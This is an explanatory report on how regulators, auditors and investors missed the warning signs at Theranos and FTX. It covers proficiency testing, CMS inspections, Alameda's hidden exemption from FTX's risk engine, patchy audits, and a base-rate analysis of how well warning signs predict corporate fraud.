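CMS enforces a 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which covers nearly every American laboratory that tests patients' samples. Each laboratory needs a certificate, qualified staff and written procedures, and inspectors visit about every two years. They examine how the laboratory works, but they do not approve new testing methods before patients receive results from them. The FDA reviews accuracy in advance, but in practice only for tests and machines that a manufacturer sells to others.

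ArentFox Schiff's *FDA's Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court* defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA maintained that these tests were medical devices under its authority, but for decades it chose not to regulate most of them, a policy it called "enforcement discretion". The policy suited hospital laboratories that adapted a test for their own patients. Theranos relied on it to sell tests to the public through a national pharmacy chain, using a machine that no regulator had reviewed.

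The nanotainer was more exposed to FDA regulation, because it travelled from the shops to the laboratory and the FDA could treat it as an ordinary device. An FDA inspector visited in August and September 2015 and described it as an uncleared medical device, according to Fortune (2016). Weeks earlier, the FDA had cleared one Theranos test, for herpes, and Holmes had presented that clearance as support for all of the company's technology.

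### Proficiency testing

Laboratories check their work in two main ways. In daily quality control, staff test a sample of known content before testing patients' samples, and they should withhold patients' results if the reading falls outside an accepted range. In proficiency testing, an approved outside body sends samples without revealing their content, then grades the laboratory's answers, usually against those of other laboratories with the same machine.

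Federal rules require a laboratory to handle proficiency samples as it handles patients' samples, and CMS can punish evasion severely. CMS revoked a small Tennessee laboratory's certificate and fined it after determining that it had deliberately sent proficiency samples elsewhere for analysis. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Medicos Para La Familia* (2019), a judge found that the laboratory had broken the rules.

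Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos's own laboratory ran proficiency samples on other manufacturers' machines while it ran patients' samples on the Edison. When staff ran the same samples on both, the results differed enough to make him doubt the Edison. Erika Cheung, a junior member of the laboratory staff, testified that regulators received the results from the conventional method, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*. The graders were therefore scoring well-tested machines from established manufacturers, and a good score was no evidence that the Edison was accurate.

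Theranos had an argument for this, since no other laboratory used the Edison, which left no group of similar machines to compare it with, and the rules let a laboratory devise its own assessment when no suitable programme exists. After the federal inspection, the company pointed out that CMS had made no finding of cheating. But any substitute assessment still had to test the Edison, and when staff did test it, the results were poor. Proper proficiency testing would have shown those results to someone outside the company.

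### Five signs and who received them

By the time the *Journal* published its first article in October 2015, at least five warning signs had reached people outside the company, including regulators.

| Sign | Available from | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors had almost no laboratory expertise | 2011 onwards | The public | The company appointed scientific advisers in 2016 |
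| Army officer David Shoemaker questioned whether the device needed FDA clearance | 2012 | The FDA, which alerted CMS | One inspection, which found no serious problem |
| Tyler Shultz complained about proficiency testing | March 2014 | New York State's health department | An official agreed that the practice would break the rules, but no public action followed |
| Theranos had published no peer-reviewed evidence for its technology | Early 2015, when a journal article pointed it out | Doctors and researchers | Theranos's lawyers pressed the author to soften his criticism |
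| Erika Cheung complained about unreliable tests | September 2015 | CMS | Inspectors arrived within days |

Theranos's directors included former cabinet secretaries, senators and generals, and a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to teaching slides from LSU Health Sciences Center. Few could have judged whether a blood analyser worked. But many start-ups choose directors for their contacts, so this was a weak sign of fraud. The larger problem was that staff who worried about accuracy had nobody on the board who was likely to understand them. Holmes also controlled most of the votes, so the directors could not have removed her.

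Shoemaker, a lieutenant colonel who advised the Army on FDA rules, had met Holmes when the military was considering a trial of the device. He doubted that Theranos could avoid FDA clearance by calling its tests laboratory-developed, and in 2012 he asked the FDA about it. According to Carreyrou's book, the FDA alerted CMS, which sent an inspector to the laboratory that August. Theranos had not yet started selling tests to the public, and the inspector saw ordinary commercial machines and found no serious problems. Holmes complained about Shoemaker to General James Mattis, who led US forces in the Middle East and wanted to try the device. The Army then offered a limited trial on leftover blood samples, which Theranos never carried out. Mattis joined the company's board after he retired from the military.

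Shoemaker asked the right question, and both agencies received it more than a year before the Walgreens launch. That was too early for an inspector to catch the company misusing the device on patients, and neither agency followed up closely once the tests went on sale.

Tyler Shultz, who worked in the laboratory, had seen the Edison give very different results for the same blood. His grandfather, former secretary of state George Shultz, was a Theranos director. In March 2014 Tyler wrote under a false name to New York's health department, which ran a proficiency-testing programme that Theranos used. An official replied that the practice he described was a form of cheating and would violate state and federal requirements, and Tyler filed an anonymous complaint. He then took his concerns to Holmes. Balwani sent a scathing reply and Tyler resigned, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

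Anyone searching the medical literature could have seen the lack of published evidence. Ioannidis (2015), in *Stealth research*, noted that Theranos had appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* but not in the peer-reviewed literature. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, on 5 January 2015 found only two articles coauthored by Theranos employees, both on unrelated subjects. Ioannidis told The Stanford Daily that the company's lawyers later tried to persuade him to recant or soften his criticism.

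Many health start-ups that were not frauds also lacked highly cited papers. In 2019 Stanford researchers examined 47 health start-ups that had reached valuations above $1 billion. According to Healthcare Dive, 10 of the 18 that were still private and 12 of the 29 that had since gone public or been acquired had no highly cited medical papers, a total of 22, or 47%. Even if every fraudulent start-up lacked such papers, their absence could only about double the estimated chance of fraud, because 1 ÷ 0.47 is 2.1. Publishing nothing at all is a stronger sign, but a company could still say it was protecting trade secrets.

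Cheung had more direct evidence. She ran samples on the Edison from October 2013 until about April 2014 and saw quality checks fail repeatedly, even after staff swapped devices. She also described staff removing data points by hand. She raised her concerns with managers, refused to run a hepatitis C sample on the Edison because she doubted the chemicals were stable, and left after Balwani told her to process samples without question. In September 2015 she wrote to CMS.

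Defence lawyers later challenged how much Cheung understood. She was a recent graduate who mostly ran experiments for others to analyse, and she agreed that the laboratory did not release patients' results while a failed check remained unresolved. That precaution would be enough if failures were occasional, but she argued that when about one check in four fails, the devices that pass are probably unreliable too.

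### What the inspectors found

Earlier inspections had found faults but had not examined the Edison. In December 2013, an inspector found that the laboratory fell short of standards for at least ten tests (Duhaime-Ross, *Government says theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety*). Carreyrou reports that managers told staff not to enter or leave the room that held the Edisons while the inspector was in the building. In April 2015, Arizona officials cited Theranos's second laboratory, in Scottsdale, for four deficiencies, including one in proficiency testing. That laboratory used ordinary machines and blood from veins, so an inspection there could have revealed little about the Edison.

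CMS inspectors began inspecting the California laboratory on 22 September 2015 and finished on site on 20 November. In a letter to the company, CMS (2016) called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey". A routine inspection was due at about that time, so Cheung's complaint probably affected what the inspectors looked at more than whether they came.

They found that 29% of quality checks on the company's own devices in October 2014 fell outside Theranos's acceptable range, and that the laboratory kept using the devices, *Fortune* reported. Laboratories commonly accept readings within two standard deviations of the expected value, and a sound test should fall outside that range about 5% of the time. If Theranos used the same limit, its devices failed almost six times as often as expected. Cheung had estimated a similar rate, one in four, from her own work months earlier. Checks on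 one testosterone-related test failed 87% of the time in February 2015, according to BioSpace's *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements*.

The commercial machines also had problems. In one round of proficiency testing in 2014, four of the laboratory's five results for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks, were unacceptable when CMS compared them with those of all participants. Theranos had picked a more favourable range for comparison.

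The most serious finding, which CMS said put patients in immediate jeopardy, concerned haematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting. Business Insider's *A very damning letter* reports that only 95 of the more than 17,000 laboratories inspectors had surveyed had serious deficiencies in this category. In this case the regulator had a base rate, which showed how unusual Theranos's deficiencies were.

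Theranos replied that the finding did not apply to the whole laboratory, and that its Arizona laboratory was by then processing over 90% of its tests. In February 2016 it sent CMS a plan of correction, which CMS rejected in March. Some of the documents the company cited were missing, and it had repeatedly said it expected no effect on patients, without explaining how it knew.

Theranos proposed to void results from any period in which the Edison's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of repeated readings divided by their average, exceeded 30%. This was a very loose limit. At exactly 30%, the company would have kept the results, even though about one reading in three would be off by more than 30 points if the true value were 100.

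A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed the data from 2014 and 2015 and found a possible effect on patients for every test the laboratory had reported from the Edison. He told Holmes that the devices appeared never to have worked properly. She blamed how the laboratory had run them. Theranos voided all the Edison results. In July 2016 CMS imposed sanctions, including a two-year ban on Holmes owning or running a laboratory (FDAnews, *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*).

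On appeal, Holmes objected that the CMS report had never determined whether the technology was accurate. She was right about the inspection's scope, which was the laboratory's practices. Determining accuracy directly required comparing test results.

### An independent comparison

*Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman, Zimmerman and colleagues, *The Journal of Clinical Investigation*, March 2016) compared 22 common tests from Theranos with the same tests from Quest and LabCorp, the two largest commercial laboratory companies, in 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona. Quest and LabCorp drew blood from a vein.

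Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two services. For 15 of the 22 tests, results differed between the services by more than chance would readily explain. Theranos's results for cholesterol and other blood fats differed too much from the other services' results for a doctor to treat them as interchangeable.

The researchers had no independent measure of the true values, so they could not prove which service was right in each case. They also could not tell which machine Theranos had used for a given sample. Some of the variation came from the time of day and from differences between people. Still, healthy volunteers should not get more abnormal results just because they change laboratories, and the extra abnormal results could have led to needless follow-up tests.

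The study came out after the *Journal*'s articles and the federal inspection, so it gave no early warning. But it needed no inside information or legal power. Walgreens, an investor or a state health department could have run a similar one as soon as the tests went on sale in 2013, for a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars investors put into the company.

### Why one complaint worked

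Shultz and Cheung had worked in the same laboratory and had much the same evidence. Shultz's complaint to New York officials led to no visible action, while CMS inspectors acted on Cheung's almost at once. Both complaints were specific, so the outcomes probably differed because of who received them. The New York officials recognised the practice as a violation, but the laboratory was in California. CMS had the power to enter it, demand its records and revoke its certificate.

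Specific evidence still mattered because it gave inspectors something to check. No rule required Theranos to publish papers or appoint scientists to its board, so a regulator who shared those doubts had nothing to enforce. Cheung's allegations concerned quality-control records that CMS had the right to see, and inspectors could confirm or refute them within days.

A journalist could investigate Theranos without deciding whether the Edison was a matter for the FDA or CMS. Carreyrou began looking into the company in early 2015 after a tip from a doctor who wrote a pathology blog, then spoke to former employees and to doctors and patients in Arizona who had received doubtful results. His October article reported that Theranos was running tests on competitors' machines, a claim the company could not dismiss as a dispute about scientific publishing. Fortune (2018) traces Theranos's later problems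 to that report. Walgreens ended its partnership with the company in June 2016.

After Shultz and Cheung came forward, Theranos's lawyers threatened them both, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. Other employees who shared their concerns may have stayed silent to avoid similar threats and legal bills.

### The convictions and the FDA rule since

The appeals court that upheld the fraud convictions also upheld an order that Holmes and Balwani repay $452 million. It later refused to rehear Holmes's case, which left her only a petition to the Supreme Court, a route that rarely succeeds (ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal*). She then asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence, of which almost six years remained in January (ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her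 prison sentence* (2026)). In September the Justice Department notified victims that she would move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 (ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026)).

The FDA tried to close the gap in May 2024 with a rule that defined laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. It planned to take four years to phase out its policy of generally not enforcing device requirements for these tests (Gonzalez, 2025, *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*). Gonzalez's law firm represented some of the plaintiffs who sued to stop the rule. Laboratories, most of which had done nothing like Theranos, objected that the rule would greatly increase their regulatory burden.

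On 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule. He held that Congress had never given the FDA authority to regulate these tests as devices, according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025). He relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The government did not appeal, Levenson (2025) reported, so the ruling stands.

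The ruling changes how one should judge the FDA's conduct before 2015. The agency believed it had a power and was choosing not to use it. If Jordan was right, the agency never had that power, and only Congress could have closed the gap. A laboratory that develops its own tests still answers mainly to CMS, whose inspectors might not examine a new method until patients have been receiving its results for months.

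## FTX: how a shortfall of customer money stayed hidden

Theranos fell into a gap between two US agencies, but no US agency inspected FTX's main exchange, FTX.com. Its owner was registered in Antigua, operated from Hong Kong and later the Bahamas, and officially turned away American customers, which put the exchange outside US inspection. FTX.com began passing customers' money to a related company when it opened in 2019, and very few people knew.

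Much of the detail comes from two complaints filed in December 2022, the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) and the *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures and other derivatives markets. Complaints contain allegations, but two of the executives involved, Caroline Ellison and Gary Wang, pleaded guilty and testified at Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial, where the jury convicted him on all seven counts.

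### How customers' money reached Alameda

FTX held its customers' deposits, matched buyers with sellers and charged a fee on each trade. Its terms of service said that customers owned the cryptocurrency in their accounts and that FTX would not lend it out. In principle, they could all have withdrawn it on the same day, whereas a bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once.

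Bankman-Fried and Wang had founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017. Bankman-Fried owned 90% of it and Wang owned 10%. Alameda was FTX's main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy or sell at any time so that other customers had someone to trade with. Ellison became its co-chief executive in 2021, but Bankman-Fried kept control.

When FTX opened, it had no suitable bank accounts for customers' dollars. It told customers to wire money to accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them in the name of North Dimension, a subsidiary whose website did not mention Alameda. Alameda staff then entered the amount in the customer's FTX account by hand. Customers saw a dollar balance in their FTX accounts, but Alameda had the dollars and spent them on its own trading. FTX opened its own bank accounts for customers around August 2020 but left the earlier deposits with Alameda.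 Its ledger recorded that money under an internal label, "fiat@ftx.com", which did not mention Alameda.

Alameda could also take money through FTX's software. Customers who borrowed to trade had to post collateral, assets FTX could sell if the loan went bad. FTX told the CFTC that its "risk engine" checked each customer's position every 30 seconds and sold assets automatically if the collateral fell too low. Bankman-Fried had engineers exempt Alameda. Code written in August 2019 and updated in May 2020 let Alameda's balance fall below zero, and another change in May 2020 stopped the risk engine from selling Alameda's assets. He also kept raising Alameda's borrowing limit, which Wang testified reached $65 billion.

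No other FTX customer had these privileges, and $65 billion was several times what all FTX's customers had on deposit. A market maker may reasonably want some leeway, because delays in moving funds can leave its account briefly short, but Alameda could also withdraw what it borrowed and spend it elsewhere. Its negative balance was in effect a loan from the other customers, who had not agreed to lend the money.

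### Why FTX's own token failed as collateral

Bankman-Fried told a colleague that he was not worried about Alameda's debt because Alameda held enough FTT, a token created by FTX, to cover it. FTX charged FTT holders lower trading fees and spent a third of its trading revenue buying and destroying tokens, which supported the price. According to the SEC's complaint against Ellison, Alameda had received its FTT for free.

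Suppose a trading firm holds 100 tokens issued by its sister exchange. A few tokens trade at $20 each, so the holding seems to be worth $2,000, and the exchange lends the firm $1,000 of customers' money against it. But there are few buyers, and each token the firm sells lowers the price by 40 cents.

| Tokens sold | Price afterwards | Cash raised | Paper value of unsold tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
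| 0 | $20 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $16 | $180 | $1,440 |
| 30 | $8 | $420 | $560 |
| 50 | $0 | $500 | $0 |

After the firm sells 30 tokens, its cash and remaining tokens are worth $980 in total, less than it owes. It can raise at most $500 by selling tokens. In general, if the price starts at *p* and falls by *k* for each token sold, the limit is *p*² ÷ 2*k*, however many tokens the firm holds.

The price would probably fall below $20 before anyone sold the collateral. People value the token because they expect the exchange to do well, so bad news about the exchange lowers the price. If it halves to $10, the firm can raise only $125. The collateral is therefore worth least when the exchange is in trouble, which is when the lender needs it most. Bitcoin would have been much better collateral because its market is far larger and its value depends much less on any one exchange, though its price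 also falls sharply at times.

The firm can also inflate its collateral by buying more tokens. Suppose it buys five for about $105, and this pushes the price up to $22. Its 105 tokens then have a paper value of $2,310, which is $310 more than before. If the exchange still lends half the paper value, the firm can borrow another $155, which is more than the five tokens cost. The SEC alleged that Alameda made automated purchases of FTT to inflate its collateral in this way, and that it used the inflated holding to borrow from outside lenders too.

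The CFTC alleged that Alameda valued its FTT at the full market price, without discounting for how much selling it would lower that price. According to the SEC, Alameda and FTX together owned most of the tokens, so there was little outside demand to absorb a large sale.

### From shortfall to collapse

In May 2022 two widely held cryptocurrencies lost almost all their value, and prices fell across the market. Alameda's lenders asked for billions of dollars back. Alameda did not have the money, so it repaid them with money borrowed from FTX's customers. Ellison testified that Alameda took around $14 billion in all and returned some of it. She also said she had prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a worried lender, and that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid the borrowing.

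That year FTX began separating Alameda's share of the old bank deposits, more than $8 billion, from the rest of the internal account. Its systems then started charging Alameda interest on the debt, which nearly exposed it. Bankman-Fried had enough control over the ledger to have the debt moved to an account that paid no interest and had no visible link to Alameda. He later called that account "our Korean friend's account".

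Bankman-Fried was meanwhile lending to struggling competitors. In June 2022 FTX gave BlockFi, a cryptocurrency lender, a $250 million credit line, which outsiders could reasonably have taken as evidence that FTX was strong. The next month Bankman-Fried told *The Wall Street Journal* that no one had "privileged access" to the exchange.

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. It listed $14.6 billion of assets at the end of June, including $3.66 billion of FTT and another $2.16 billion of FTT posted as collateral, together about 40% of the total. Four days later the head of Binance, a competing exchange and former FTX shareholder, said Binance would sell its FTT, then worth over $500 million. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX paused withdrawals on 8 November, and the price of FTT fell about 80%. Binance agreed to buy FTX that day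 but backed out the next, after looking at FTX's books. On 11 November FTX and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy.

### The signs and who held them

| Sign | Available from | Who held it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried controlled both the exchange and its main market maker | May 2019 | The public | Three and a half years |
| FTX's code let Alameda borrow without limit or enough collateral | August 2019 to May 2020 | A few executives and engineers | Two and a half to three years |
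| FTX had no proper board | 2021 | Investors | Over a year |
| Two smaller audit firms each covered part of the group | 2021 | Investors who received the accounts | Over a year |
| LedgerX staff found Alameda's exemption | Spring 2022 | Staff and managers inside the group | About six months |
| The FDIC ordered FTX US to correct a false claim | August 2022 | The public | 12 weeks |
| CoinDesk reported how much FTT Alameda held | 2 November 2022 | The public | Nine days |

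The shared ownership of FTX and Alameda was the earliest public sign. Alameda profited from trading against FTX's customers, so Bankman-Fried had an obvious incentive to favour it. Ellison acknowledged the common ownership in an August 2022 interview but said Alameda received no special treatment. Such a conflict of interest is a reason to check a company's claims, but it does not by itself predict fraud. Tether, which issues the largest dollar-linked cryptocurrency, has shown several of the same signs and survived.

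Investors noticed the conflict and the weak board. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm invested $278 million in FTX and lost it, testified that he had worried about Alameda getting preferential treatment. He also asked about the board, and Bankman-Fried resisted having investors on it. Paradigm invested anyway. It could have made the investment conditional on a real board and an inspection of Alameda's account, but other investors were competing to buy the shares.

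The new chief executive, John Ray, had run the remains of the energy company Enron after its fraud, but he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" (Fortune, 2022). Ray told the bankruptcy court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that many companies in the FTX group had never held a board meeting. The group had no list of its bank accounts. Staff asked for payments in an online chat and supervisors approved them with emojis, according to Protos' *FTX bankruptcy*. Ray saw all this within a week of taking over. A visiting regulator or a persistent investor could have found much of it earlier, since noticing a missing list of bank accounts takes no expertise.

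Robert Cleary, the independent examiner in FTX's bankruptcy, reported in May 2024 that the company had paid more than $25 million to settle with whistleblowers. Companies often settle with former employees, and a settlement does not prove the complaint was right. But because FTX settled privately, regulators and customers could not compare the complaints. Cleary's second report, later that year, found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advised FTX before its collapse and then represented it in the bankruptcy, had known of the fraud.

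*The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that staff at LedgerX, an American company that FTX had bought, found Alameda's exemption in the code in the spring of 2022. LedgerX's chief risk officer raised it with her superior and lost her job that August. This was the most direct warning, because anyone who read the code could confirm it.

In its August 2022 letter, the FDIC told FTX US, the group's smaller exchange for Americans, to remove statements suggesting that government insurance protected money held with FTX. The exchange's president had tweeted that employers' direct deposits went into FDIC-insured bank accounts in customers' names. He deleted the tweet after the letter. The agency sent similar letters to four other companies the same day, including a personal-finance website, so receiving one was weak evidence of fraud. The FDIC also had no power to examine an exchange.

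CoinDesk's report was much stronger evidence, because it let readers compare Alameda's assets with the thin market for FTT. Although it did not mention customers' money, readers inferred that a firm so dependent on FTT might be unable to pay its debts, and withdrew their deposits in case FTX could not pay either.

### What the audits covered

FTX gave investors audited accounts and promised that the accounts fairly presented its finances. Ray divided the group into four parts, and no firm had audited all four.

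| Part of the group | Main business | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| US | FTX US and LedgerX | Armanino |
| Dotcom | FTX.com | Prager Metis |
| Alameda | Trading | None that Ray found |
| Ventures | Investments in other companies | None that Ray found |

According to CryptoSlate's *New FTX CEO John Ray’s statement on bankruptcy case*, Ray knew one of FTX's auditors, Armanino, professionally but had not heard of the other, Prager Metis. Prager Metis advertised itself as the first accounting firm with a headquarters in the metaverse, a virtual world. FTX chose and paid both firms, as companies normally do with their auditors. Similar questions arise about who pays the evaluators of AI models.

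The division mattered because the fraud consisted of transfers between FTX.com and Alameda, and an auditor of FTX.com could see only one side of them. That side should still have raised questions, because an auditor can compare what an exchange owes its customers with what it holds in its own name. The SEC alleged that the audited accounts omitted Alameda's credit line.

In September 2024 the SEC charged Prager Metis over its two audits of FTX. The SEC alleged that the firm had not properly assessed whether it was competent to do the work, had failed to understand the risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda, and had wrongly stated that the audits met professional standards. Prager Metis agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty in that case without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC accused it of negligence and did not allege that it knew of the fraud.

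Auditors also had to rely on executives who lied to them. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that the company had backdated transactions to push its 2021 revenue above $1 billion. Even when executives are honest, auditors of a private company normally give an opinion on its accounts, not on whether its internal controls work, so investors who took a clean opinion as approval of FTX's software or management were mistaken.

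### Where the regulators stood

The CFTC regulated LedgerX, which FTX US bought in October 2021 and renamed FTX US Derivatives. The CFTC could prosecute fraud in the wider cryptocurrency market but had no routine power to inspect exchanges where people simply bought and sold coins. It did not supervise FTX.com, which had never registered with it. The CFTC later alleged that some Americans could trade on FTX.com despite the official ban.

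In December 2021 LedgerX applied to the CFTC for permission to offer customers leveraged trades, made partly with borrowed money, without a broker. In traditional futures markets, brokers collect collateral from customers and cover losses when a customer cannot pay. FTX proposed having software do this around the clock. The CFTC asked for public comments, and established firms that stood to lose business, such as the exchange operator CME Group, objected. The CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, told senators after FTX collapsed that he and his staff had met FTX's team ten times in 14 months about the application. LedgerX withdrew it in November 2022.

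The application rested on the claim that automatic selling would control risk, and FTX.com was the place to test that claim on a large scale. If the CFTC had asked which accounts the software exempted there, an honest answer would have revealed Alameda's exemption. The CFTC did not supervise FTX.com, but it could have refused the application if FTX had not answered honestly.

Bankman-Fried also lobbied for a Senate bill, introduced in August 2022, that would have given the CFTC authority over ordinary cryptocurrency trading. The bill would have required registered exchanges to keep customers' assets separate, but it would probably not have reached FTX.com, so he may have wanted a regulator only for the American business. In February 2022 he had testified to a Senate committee that FTX "segregates customer assets from its own assets", a statement the CFTC later called false. The appeals court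 that upheld his conviction found that he had spent customers' money on political contributions, among other things.

The SEC regulates securities, and much of the industry disputed whether cryptocurrencies counted. The SEC brought no case against FTX before the collapse. Its complaint afterwards concerned people who had bought FTX's shares, which were clearly securities. FTX had raised over $1.8 billion from them, including about $1.1 billion from some 90 American investors.

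The Securities Commission of The Bahamas had the closest formal relationship with the international business. In September 2021 it registered a local subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, under a 2020 law on digital assets. The subsidiary's written policy, dated August 2021, required it to hold customers' money in clearly marked accounts and forbade it to use that money for its own operations. The commission froze the subsidiary's assets on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. By then most of the customers' money had gone. Ray's team and the Bahamian liquidators later disputed which court should handle the subsidiary's case, according to ION Analytics' *New FTX CEO alleges ‘complete failure of corporate controls’*.

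### The units that kept customers' assets

LedgerX's customers lost nothing. CFTC rules required LedgerX to keep their assets separate, and according to the CFTC's complaint, it had its own bank accounts and appeared to have accounted for the money properly throughout. Many FTX staff, including Wang, could open FTX US's code, database and ledgers, but not LedgerX's. When FTX US executives feared a shortfall in early November 2022, they asked Wang and a colleague to check. The two found one at FTX US, and Alameda sent more than $185 million to fill it.

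Customers of FTX Japan also got their assets back. Japan had tightened its rules after thefts from exchanges, notably Mt. Gox, which collapsed in 2014, and Coincheck, which lost about $500 million of customers' cryptocurrency in 2018. Exchanges had to place customers' cash in trust and keep at least 95% of customers' cryptocurrency offline. FTX entered the market in 2022 by buying an exchange already under these rules. As the group failed, Japan's financial regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan reopened withdrawals in February 2023.

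The same owner controlled all these companies, so ownership cannot explain the contrast between them. Registration alone cannot explain it either, because the Bahamian unit was registered and FTX US held state licences. The Bahamian unit had also promised in writing to keep customers' money separate. At LedgerX, FTX's engineers could not access the ledgers, and in Japan a trust held the cash, so taking customers' money from either would have meant getting past someone outside Bankman-Fried's circle.

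There are other explanations. FTX bought both units from other owners, so they came with systems and staff that Bankman-Fried had not chosen. Both were small compared with FTX.com, and he may not have needed their money. LedgerX also required customers to fund their positions in full, which left less room for losses. But if he had needed the money, taking it would have been much harder.

### The appeal and the repayments

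On 12 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, his sentence and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. The judges called the government's evidence, "conservatively stated, robust" (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

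On 10 September Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court, which has not announced whether it will hear the case. He argues that prosecutors should not have presented evidence of customers' losses and that the forfeiture is unconstitutionally large. The government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

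FTX's bankruptcy estate began its fifth round of payments, of about $900 million, on 31 July 2026. Unchained reports that this brought customers of both FTX.com and FTX US to 105% of their approved claims. Small claims reached 120%. Some claims remain in dispute, so not everyone has received that much.

The percentages make the outcome look better than it was. The court valued each claim at prices on 11 November 2022, when the market was close to its lowest point in years. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and has received about $17,700, but bitcoin traded above $100,000 for much of 2025.

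A run can ruin a sound bank, but what Bankman-Fried still describes as "a run on the bank" would not have ruined FTX if the exchange had kept customers' assets available as it promised. Some of the money for repayments came from investments that later rose in value. In 2024 the estate sold FTX's shares in Anthropic, bought for $500 million, for about $1.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). Customers had carried the risk of those investments without knowing it. At sentencing, Judge Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for any money customers might recover.

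## How well warning signs predict failure

FTX had a weak board, patchy audits and an owner with a conflict of interest, but many companies with those features never collapse. How strongly a warning sign predicts failure depends on the share of all companies that fail (the base rate), the share of failing companies that show the sign (its hit rate) and the share of sound companies that show it (its false-alarm rate).

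### From a sign to a probability

Suppose 200 of 10,000 companies are going to fail, a base rate of 2%. If a warning sign appears at 80% of those companies and 10% of the rest, 160 failing companies and 980 sound ones show it. A company with the sign then has about a 14% chance of failing (160 in 1,140). That is seven times the base rate, but about six in seven companies with the sign will not fail.

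A second sign of the same strength raises the chance to 57% if the two are independent, meaning that showing one makes a company no more likely to show the other, both among failing companies and among sound ones.

But signs often share a cause. A founder who dislikes oversight may keep outsiders off the board, hire a weak auditor and dodge technical questions, so seeing all three is not much stronger evidence than seeing one. Suppose that among companies with one sign, 90% of those that fail and half of those that are sound also show a second. A company with both signs then has only a 23% chance of failing.

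| Companies | Will fail | Will not fail | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Without the sign | 40 | 8,820 | 0.5% |
| With the sign | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| With two independent signs | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| With two signs that share a cause | 144 | 490 | 23% |

A warning sign multiplies the odds of failure by its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Here that is 80 ÷ 10, or 8, so odds of 2 to 98 become 16 to 98, about a 14% chance. The starting odds matter as much as the sign. If 10% of companies were going to fail, the same sign would mean a 47% chance of failure.

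### How much fraud there is and who finds it

The rate of fraud at large companies may be closer to 10% than 2%. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the rate from the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Its clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) all had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed.

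The three economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. On those assumptions, if fraud came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, people would normally find a third of fraud.

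The best estimate is that a third of securities fraud at large companies comes to light, though estimates range from 29% to 52% depending on the measure of fraud. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that was later detected. If that was a third of the total, about 10% would have been committing fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled out of court. One of the two measures behind the best estimate uses only 21 cases. Andersen's clients might also have been unusually dishonest, although fraud had come to light at them no more often than at other companies before 2001, and there was again no significant difference after 2003. If the extra scrutiny missed some fraud, the true total is higher.

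Hidden fraud makes warning signs look less reliable than they are. If 1,000 of 10,000 companies commit fraud and 330 of those are exposed, a sign with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before appears at 800 fraudulent companies and 900 honest ones. A company with the sign therefore has a 47% chance of being fraudulent. A researcher who knew only about the exposed cases would count 264 frauds among the 1,700 companies with the sign and put the chance at 16%. Over a third of the apparent false alarms would be frauds that nobody had found.

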